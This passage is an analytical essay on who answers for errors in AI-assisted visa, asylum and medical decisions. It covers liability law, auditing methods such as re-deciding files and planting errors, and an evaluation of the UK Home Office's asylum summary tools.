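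But the hospital could have predicted that a new scanner might affect the software, and could have tested for this. Similarly, the invented visa office can't tell which of its 1,700 flags are false, but it knows that about 900 are, so it is responsible for choosing to act on the flags. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest when applied to blame for a single surprising error, and weaker when applied to responsibility for taking a known or discoverable risk.

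### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the more common problem may be that the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator often protects the technological system instead, by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. The operators relied on a control panel light and thought the valve was shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame.

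The officer who refused the baker was in a similar position. "No source found" meant "no source found in pages 1 to 37", and only her name was on the decision. Unlike the operators, she could have checked directly by opening the last page. Elish's idea is a reason not to give her all the blame, but she should still answer for skipping a page. The supplier and the office should answer for a screen that hid the failure.

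The radiologist had more control, since she had the whole image and the training to read it. But she had no second reader who might have caught her mistake, because the hospital had used the software's score to decide when one was needed. A hospital policy that "the radiologist remains fully responsible" would make her answer for a staffing decision she didn't make.

In the *Vanderbilt Law Review* article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine kinds of role that a person in the loop might have, and taking responsibility is only one of them. They recommend that lawmakers make the intended role clear and regulate the whole system of people and software, instead of carelessly adding a person to it. An officer whose main role is to take the blame does little to protect applicants.

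### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control that could justify holding someone responsible. They were thinking particularly of autonomous weapons, but the conditions also apply to offices and hospitals.

The first is **tracking**, which requires the system, including its users, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. For a visitor visa, the reasons include whether the applicant can pay for her trip. The arrangement failed this condition because the baker's receipt should have changed the result and didn't. The hospital's arrangement failed it for some images from the new scanner, because a tumour in the image did not lead to closer reading.

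The second is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The officer knew why the £2,600 mattered, but not that the software skipped photographs. An engineer at the supplier may have known about the photographs, but not that a receipt could decide a visa. Tracing required one person to know both facts and accept responsibility. At the hospital, that person could have been a head of radiology who had tested the software on the new scanner before deciding which images needed one reader.

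An office can test for tracking by adding a decisive document to copies of closed files and counting how often the result changes. It is less clear how responsive a system has to be, or whose reasons should count when managers want speed and applicants want care. The conditions also don't settle who should pay the woman with cancer. They are most useful before a system goes live, when the office can still find or train someone who meets the second condition.

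### When a public authority gets it wrong

A visitor who is wrongly refused a visa often gets no compensation. If an English court finds the refusal unlawful, perhaps because the official breached the *Tameside* duty of inquiry, it will usually quash the decision and have the Home Office decide again. The applicant doesn't receive damages just because the decision was unlawful.

She needs a further claim to get money, such as a breach of human rights, deliberate abuse of power, or misuse of her personal data. Negligence claims are difficult. In *Mohammed* (2011), the Court of Appeal rejected negligence claims from migrants who had waited years for the Home Office to let them stay. Someone the Home Office detained unlawfully is in a much stronger position, because detention without legal authority is itself a ground for damages.

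The baker might have a data protection claim, since the office relied on an incomplete version of her file, but any compensation would probably be small. If she missed her sister's wedding, no court could undo that. The threat of compensation therefore gives an authority little reason to fix a fault that costs 212 people a few hundred pounds each. Regulators, auditors and ministers have to press authorities to fix such faults instead.

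### Following or rejecting medical AI

Patients have a clearer route because they can sue for negligence. In England, under *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, a doctor is normally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. American courts also generally compare the doctor's conduct with what competent colleagues would have done.

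Neither following AI nor rejecting it is therefore a defence in itself. A doctor who gives a dangerous dose because software recommended it may be negligent if other doctors would have noticed the danger. A doctor who rejects a correct warning may not be negligent if her reasons were sound given what she knew. What counts as negligence could change as AI becomes part of ordinary care. If most hospitals came to use software that detected a certain kind of bleeding, it would be harder to defend a doctor who ignored the software's warning without checking it.

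Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting AI advice can put doctors at greater risk of liability than accepting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice was at less risk of liability than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

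In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. This rose to 73% when AI had flagged the bleed, and was 50% when AI had missed it too, though the difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance. These figures aren't forecasts of real verdicts, because real juries hear evidence from both sides and English negligence cases almost never have a jury.

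A radiologist may reasonably fear that a logged flag will be used against her. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 mammograms, and five of those 100 women have cancer. If the radiologist protects herself by recalling all of them, 95 women will have a false alarm. A record of why she dismissed a flag gives her some protection, so clinicians have a good reason to support fuller logs.

### The hospital's share

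In England, a National Health Service patient would normally sue the hospital trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The trust can also be negligent itself, for example by changing the scanner without testing the software. The woman with the missed cancer can therefore bring one claim against an organisation able to pay, without having to guess whether the radiologist or the managers were more at fault.

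The woman must still prove that someone fell below the standard of care, and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. A shadow that is obvious to experts who know where the tumour grew may have been easy to miss in January. If the radiologist read the image carefully and the hospital had tested the software properly, she may have no claim against either, even though the software was wrong.

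### The new rules for software providers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may help in cases like this because it doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, according to National Law Review, so when the hospital's software entered the market could decide which rules apply. Britain still has its own 1987 act, based on the 1985 one.

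The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because nobody can expect software to find every cancer. It would be much better evidence if the software performed far worse on images from a common scanner and hospitals had not been warned.

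Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't. That gives providers a strong reason to keep logs for longer than six months. The provider also can't reduce its liability to the patient by showing that the radiologist missed the tumour too. This rule is important for hybrid systems because there is nearly always a person who could share the blame. Providers have some defences. In many countries, one is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A learning system's unforeseeable mistake might fall under that defence, which would leave something like Matthias's gap.

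The directive helps the baker much less. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not a lost air fare or a missed visit. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

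### Giving each duty to someone who can perform it

An organisation can prevent many arguments about blame by assigning duties before anything goes wrong, and only to people with the power to perform them. An officer can read page 38, but she can't rewrite the software or cut her own caseload. Without a clear assignment, finding out who had which powers may take a disclosure order like the one in the *Lokken* case.

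Organisations need to take particular care in assigning the power to stop a system. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Someone must be able to do this outside working hours without a committee's approval.

| Duty | Who has the power to perform it | Evidence that they did |
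|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use the software, and accept its known error rates | Head of visa operations; hospital's medical director | Signed decision with test results attached |
| Disclose what the software can't read or detect, and announce changes | Provider's product lead | Dated list of faults and versions |
| Log inputs and outputs, and warn users when an input fails | Provider's engineering lead | Successful reconstruction of a test case |
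| Retest after a change of model, prompt or scanner | Deployer's technical lead; head of radiology | Results from before and after the change |
| Give reviewers enough time and a second reader where needed | Operations manager; head of radiology | Caseloads and staffing records |
| Read the evidence, check quotations and give honest reasons | Officer, tribunal member or clinician | Record of the individual decision |
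| Suspend the software when it fails | Named senior official on duty | Time between the first report and the suspension |
| Keep records long enough, and limit who sees them | Deployer's records manager | Deletion dates and access log |
| Correct the decision and find others with the same fault | Head of visa operations; hospital's patient safety lead | List of reopened cases and their results |
| Pay compensation where the law requires it | Public authority, hospital or provider | Insurance or a budget, and payments made |

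## Auditing the system and opening it to outside scrutiny

An office can keep perfect records, give every duty to the right person and still wrongly refuse hundreds of visas. To find out how often this happens, someone has to audit finished decisions, treating the officer and the software as one system. The office can do much of this itself, but it has an interest in a favourable audit, so outsiders need a way to check its findings.

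### What an override rate hides

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software can log it automatically, but a high rate does not prove that officers think for themselves. Suppose two officers at the invented visa office each handle the same 1,700 flags, of which 900 are false. The first lifts a quarter of the flags at random without opening the files. The second reads the files and lifts half of the false flags and none of the correct ones, which comes to about 26% of all the flags.

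| | Officer who lifts flags at random | Officer who reads the files |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 425 (25%) | 450 (26%) |
| False flags lifted | 225 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Correct flags lifted | 200 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Refusals that are wrong | 675 of 1,275 (53%) | 450 of 1,250 (36%) |
| Grants that are wrong | 400 of 8,725 (4.6%) | 200 of 8,750 (2.3%) |

Their override rates are almost identical, but the first officer wrongly refuses 225 more people and gives visas to 200 more who don't qualify.

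Checking whether each override was right also doesn't show whether an officer can tell false flags from correct ones. The first officer's overrides were right 53% of the time, but 53% of all the flags are false, so anyone choosing at random would do as well. She overrode 25% of the false flags and 25% of the correct ones, which shows that she wasn't telling them apart.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 25% to 10%, the supplier may have improved the software, or officers may have given up challenging its recommendations. The rate is still useful for spotting extremes, such as officers who almost never override the software.

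### Re-deciding files and planting errors

To measure those shares, an auditor has to know the right answers. She can draw finished files at random and give each one to two experienced officers, who decide it again without seeing the software's output, the original decision or each other's answer. Using two officers shows how often people disagree even without software. If the officers disagree with the original decision on 9% of files and with each other on 8%, the 9% may reflect little more than ordinary differences of judgement.

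The audit sample has to include granted visas. An audit of refusals alone would miss the 200 ineligible applicants whom the software failed to flag. Appeals won't reveal them either, because applicants who get a visa don't appeal.

Checking a sample of decisions can reveal problems that applicants have no reason to complain about. In August and September 2025, a team at the UK Home Office sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found too little evidence behind 37 of them, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calls those grants "likely to be incorrect". That may go too far, since an applicant can be a refugee even if the interviewer asked too few questions to establish it. But the lack of evidence was still a serious problem.

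A simple random sample can also miss problems in a small group. Suppose an audit of 1,000 files finds an overall error rate of 9%, with 7% among 900 common cases and 27% among 100 applicants who needed an interpreter for a rare language. The 27% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the auditor would learn almost nothing from a group of ten. She should draw enough files from each group she cares about, then weight the results by the groups' real sizes to get the overall rate. She should also compare how often the office refuses *qualified* applicants in each group, because overall refusal rates can differ for good reasons.

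Re-deciding files shows how good the results are, but not whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes or the software makes few. An auditor can test this by planting errors. She takes closed asylum files, puts a known mistake into each summary and sends them to caseworkers as ordinary work. She leaves the police visit on page 31 out of some summaries and adds an arrest that never happened to others, because caseworkers may be much better at spotting inventions than omissions. If they catch 60% of the planted mistakes, and 20% of real summaries contain a similar one, about 8% of real files will reach a decision with a mistake that nobody noticed.

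Some test files should contain no mistakes, because otherwise a caseworker who distrusts everything will look like an excellent reviewer. Staff should know that the office runs these tests, but not when. The audit team has to remove the test files before anyone sends a letter to an applicant.

### How many files to check

The number of files depends on how precise the answer has to be. Let *p* be the error rate the auditor expects, *d* the margin of error she will accept, and *z* a number that reflects how confident she wants to be, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence. She then needs:

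*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating an error rate of about 9% to within two percentage points requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02², or about 787 files. At 18 minutes per file, one officer would need about 31 working days to re-decide them all. If two officers each re-decided every file, each would need about 31 days.

Halving the margin of error to one percentage point takes about 3,150 files. The auditor also has to guess *p* before she starts, and if the true rate is 22%, she needs about 1,650 files to keep the original two-point margin. She needs a full sample from each group whose error rate she wants to estimate this precisely.

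The required sample hardly depends on the size of the office. With a standard correction for small populations, it falls from 787 files to 730 for an office with 10,000 files and to 778 for one with 70,000. The share of files covered is therefore a poor main test of an audit. A random 1% of a large caseload can be enough, but even half of the files could be useless if they all came from one friendly team.

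### Two pilots at the Home Office

The British Home Office tested its asylum tools before using them widely and published the results. In two eight-week rounds in 2024, 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the tool that summarises interviews, while 15 colleagues in each round worked without it. Those with the tool logged 334 cases, and those without it logged 95. Later that year, 50 decision-makers used the policy-search tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214.

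The Home Office reports that summaries cut the time needed to review each transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The evaluation concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Reviewers checked only a sample of the decisions. Even if they had checked all 429 from the summary pilot, the comparison would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a tool that made one decision in 15 worse could easily have gone unnoticed. Specialists had also removed the worst 9% of summaries before any decision-maker saw them, so the pilot tested only vetted summaries.

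Campaigners often repeat that 23% of users lacked full confidence in the summaries, but the survey behind that figure had only 26 responses, so it represents about six people.

The evaluation acknowledged that the Home Office had picked the units because they were available, and that there were too few cases to test for different outcomes across all groups. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages, and evaluating them again on a larger scale after deployment.

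### What happened after the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. Outsiders have learned how the tools have performed since then mostly from the six-month investigation by Open Rights Group. The group worked with two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who put questions to ministers.

Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first review, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed again. Those 30 are 15% of the original 203, and both percentages are well above the pilot's 9%.

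The comparison isn't exact, because the experts applied a different test from the pilot's. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post, quotes the department's description of the new test. A summary fails if experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a consistency score of 2 or below. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone can't fail a summary. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new test therefore seems less strict about omissions, the errors caseworkers are least likely to notice, yet more summaries failed it.

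The campaign's figure that experts checked only 0.3% of summaries is an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000 cases, which is four months at the department's average of 17,515 cases a month. Some of those cases may not have had a summary.

The low percentage matters less than two other problems: the Home Office hasn't explained how it chose the 203 summaries, and 203 is far too few to compare groups. If it chose them at random, the true failure rate in the first review was probably between 16% and 28%, which is precise enough to cause alarm. But a nationality that made up a tenth of the sample would have about 20 summaries, with a margin of error of 18 points.

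The biggest change since the pilot is that caseworkers now normally get summaries that no specialist has checked. If 22% of 70,000 summaries would fail the experts' test, that is more than 15,000 cases in four months. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in that time. Illingworth notes that this count reflects how the inbox is used rather than how good the summaries are.

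The search tool gets even less attention. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated in April that expert testing of the tool was continuing. By August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped. A mistake about conditions in the applicant's country could now go straight into the reasons for a refusal.

### The government's answers

Ministers' main defence is that the caseworker remains responsible. She must read all the evidence before deciding, and regular quality checks assess whether she considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If these safeguards work, a bad summary does little harm, because she will find the missing fact in the transcript.

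Illingworth objects that the department measured its 23-minute saving in time spent reading transcripts, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. The objection is good but slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can follow the full version faster without skipping any of it. Still, a caseworker who reads a transcript in 49 minutes instead of 72 is probably reading parts of it less closely. Testing caseworkers with summaries that deliberately leave out details would show whether those parts matter, but nobody outside the department knows of any such test.

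The quality checks are also a weaker safeguard than ministers imply. In the year to October 2025, only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory by Tuckett's calculation, or 62% by the Home Office's, against a target of 75%. Another 40% were unsatisfactory but probably had the right outcome, and 6% fell into the worst category, which covers probably wrong outcomes and serious failures on matters such as safeguarding. When senior caseworkers reviewed the work of the specialists who carry out these checks, they found only 38% of the specialists' assessments satisfactory. Of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey, 84% thought that managers put quantity first.

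Almost all of these decisions came before the full rollout of the summary tool, so they provide a baseline but don't show that AI made decisions worse. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the worst category from 6% to 9%, the Home Office would need about 1,200 decisions from before the rollout and 1,200 from after it. It already samples about 3,000 a year. Adding a question about whether the summary matched the transcript would make this existing check a useful audit, if the department also improved its checkers.

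When asked about error rates in April, Norris gave the pilot's figures, and a day later told Parliament that "comprehensive monitoring is in place". The two answers are compatible because the summary tool wasn't yet in general use, but the monitoring that followed seems to have consisted of 203 checks and an inbox. The department plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are still in "early deployment and iteration". Although an audit of changing software goes out of date quickly, every caseworker already has the tool, and the decisions it influences may be final for the applicants.

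The Home Office also accepts that it did not follow the government's AI Playbook, and cited the pilots as the reason. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out that the Playbook appeared in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

Open Rights Group questions whether the tools save time. Average monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. These figures don't show whether the tools save time, because the backlog had already shrunk and decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year. Output might have fallen further without the tools.

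### What outsiders can see and compel

Each kind of outside scrutiny gives access to different information, and few of them can force anyone to act:

| Form of scrutiny | What it can reveal | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and equality impact assessments | The department's own view of the risks | Little by themselves, but courts and regulators can examine them |
| UK transparency register | That a tool exists, its purpose and how staff use it | Nothing directly |
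| Canada's published assessments | Answers about the system and its impact level | Safeguards that depend on the level |
| EU database | Basic facts about listed high-risk systems | Registration before use |
| Inspector of borders and immigration | Files, internal data and what staff say | A published report, but not obedience to it |
| Independent auditor | Whatever its contract allows, including live errors | Whatever its contract allows |
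| Regulator or court | Internal documents and evidence | Changes to the system, or an end to unlawful use |

An **impact assessment** is most useful before an office commits to a tool. The Home Office says it carried out equality and data protection assessments for its asylum tools before the pilots, but campaigners object that nobody outside can judge them. In April, Tapp (2026) promised in another written answer, *Asylum*, to publish the equality assessments "in due course" but made no commitment on the data protection ones, which the department has since released only with redactions. An assessment written before a pilot also needs updating, because it can't include the error rate found after the rollout.

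**Britain's transparency register**, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, should at least let people discover that a tool exists, but neither asylum tool is on it. The Home Office has one entry, about visitor visas. It says that work on the asylum tools began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all registered their summarising tools, so registration does not seem especially difficult.

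Canada's directive requires departments to publish the results of their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Outsiders can read the answers and argue that a system belongs at a higher impact level, but the published form doesn't have to include recent error rates.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of most listed high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, to register in a public database. But systems for migration, asylum, border control and policing are registered in less detail, in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. When these rules take effect in December 2027, the public will be able to look up software that prioritises emergency calls but not software that assesses visa applicants.

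Australia's Department of Home Affairs promises to keep an up-to-date register of the AI it operates, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. An internal register should help the department manage risks, but applicants can learn from it only if the department publishes the entries.

Inspectors can find uses of AI that no register would contain and that an audit of approved tools alone would miss. When Tuckett's team surveyed decision-makers in July 2025, 38 of 252 reported using AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors then found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

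But the inspector can only recommend changes. In 2021 the inspectorate asked the Home Office to publish a standard for how long asylum decisions should take, and the recommendation was still open nearly five years later. Reports also go first to the home secretary, who lays them before Parliament. Tuckett sent this one in March, and it came out in June.

**An independent auditor** could do the work that the other forms leave out, such as re-deciding files and planting errors in live summaries. The result would depend heavily on the contract, which should let the auditor choose the sample, see the software's output as caseworkers see it, and publish without the department's approval. The fee should be the same whatever the auditor finds. UNHCR's *Quality Protection Partnership* describes how the UN refugee agency has worked on the quality of British asylum decisions since 2004, with the Home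 Office's agreement and funding. That arrangement depends on goodwill, but it shows that outsiders can work on sensitive casework.

### How Homeland Security classifies its tools

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI, which makes it at least formally more open than the Home Office. The inventory also shows how an agency can use human review to avoid stricter rules.

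A 2025 White House memo requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate staff training, a way for affected people to appeal and a chance for the public to comment, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

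The memo presumes that some kinds of tool are high-impact, but DHS has argued that several of its tools in those categories are not, because staff don't rely fully on the output. Froude (2026) gives the example of surveillance towers on the border in the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. The towers' software scans camera images and alerts agents when it classifies something as likely to be a person. DHS argues that the software "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

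Froude's case is strong for the decision to send agents. If nobody would have gone to that spot without the alert, the alert was surely a principal basis for going. The case is less clear for an arrest, because by then the agents have seen the person and can ask questions. Froude argues that an encounter with armed agents can by itself significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety. If so, the towers meet the definition whatever happens next.

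The memo's wording helps this argument because it refers to "*a* principal basis". A decision can therefore have more than one, and software can still be one of them when a person reviews its output. But Froude's more general claim, that people can't review an output without being influenced by it, is too broad. Almost any tool has some influence, including a search engine, and a rule that treated them all as high-impact would leave agencies filling in forms about trivial software.

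A better test is whether reviewers often reach a different result when the software is wrong. An agency that wants to rely on human review should have to show that they do, either by planting errors in the output or by comparing its reviewers with staff who didn't see the output. At present, DHS can cite human review as a reason to skip the assessment that might have examined whether that review works.

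Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) go further in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in *Just Security*, and argue that DHS has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Still, the inventory lets critics see which tools DHS has and why it classifies them as it does. People who want to challenge the Home Office's asylum summaries have had to piece that information together from parliamentary questions.

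### When secrecy is justified

Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret. If a visa office published the exact pattern of bank deposits that triggers a fraud flag, fraudsters would change their deposits. The office might then respond with more intrusive checks on everyone, which could harm honest applicants.

But officials can apply this argument too broadly. Chiusi found that British officials routinely cite national security to refuse or redact information about AI in immigration, and that in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Chiusi recommends a narrower definition of national security and a robust public register. Outsiders can't tell how many of these refusals were justified because they can't see what officials withheld, which is a reason for independent review.

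A useful test for each item is whether disclosing it would enable somebody to cheat. Disclosing a tool's existence, purpose, supplier, error rate or the number of files in its last audit would rarely do so. For example, a fraudster gains little from learning that 22% of asylum summaries failed a check. The prompt for the summary tool, which the Home Office has refused to disclose, is harder to judge, but it presumably contains instructions for condensing an interview rather than for detecting lies. If one line is sensitive, the department could remove it and publish the rest.

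Departments also withhold information because of cost, not just security. Illingworth reports that the Home Office refused five of ten freedom of information requests about the asylum tools because answering would cost too much. A department that kept its audit results in one place could answer such questions cheaply, and a public register would make many of them unnecessary.

Details that would help fraudsters can still go to someone outside the department. Under the law on borders inspections, the home secretary may leave passages out of a published report for reasons of national security or someone's safety, but the inspector has already read the evidence and written the full version. Fraud rules could work the same way, with an inspector or a court seeing everything and the public getting the error rates. The department could also publish old rules once it has replaced them, so that researchers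 could study how the rules affected different groups.

### When to suspend a system

The office should decide what would make it stop using a tool before it sees any results. Otherwise there will always be a reason to wait for one more month of data. For a tool like the asylum summariser, it could suspend use if:

- the share of failed summaries exceeds a limit set in advance
- qualified applicants from one group face clearly more wrongful refusals than others, and the tool seems to be responsible
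- reviewers miss more than an agreed share of planted errors
- the supplier changes the model and nobody has retested it
- regular checks stop, or the logs needed for them are missing
- one mistake sends somebody into serious danger, at least until the office knows the cause.

The first condition also needs a rule about uncertainty. If the limit were 9%, the pilot's removal rate, a lenient rule would suspend the tool only when the whole margin of error was above 9%. The results of the 203 live checks would trigger suspension even under that rule. The failure rate is between about 16% and 28% based on the first review, and between about 10% and 20% based on the more generous figure of 30 failures. These estimates assume that the sample was random and ignore the change in the test.

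A stricter rule would allow the tool only when the whole margin lies *below* the limit, so the office would have to show that the tool is good enough. With 203 checks, the tool would then be allowed only if the experts found no more than about ten failures. The lenient rule may be enough for software that sorts visitor visas, where an unnecessary suspension delays thousands of people and most mistakes can be fixed. For asylum, the stricter rule seems right, because the applicant bears the risk and can't run the test herself.

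Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools now. If the pilot's saving of 23 minutes per case holds for all 17,515 cases a month, working without summaries would take caseworkers about 6,700 more hours each month, and applicants would wait longer. Some caseworkers might also go back to using ChatGPT, which would be worse. The department could instead have specialists vet every summary, as it did in the pilot. If it can't spare the specialists, the published evidence supports pausing the summary tool until someone independent has tested it. There is too little recent evidence to say how well the search tool works, which is a reason to restart testing it at once.

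Stopping the tool doesn't correct decisions caseworkers have already made. The office would need to find the refusals that involved a failed summary and have someone decide them again from the transcript, starting with the cases of people who face removal from the country.
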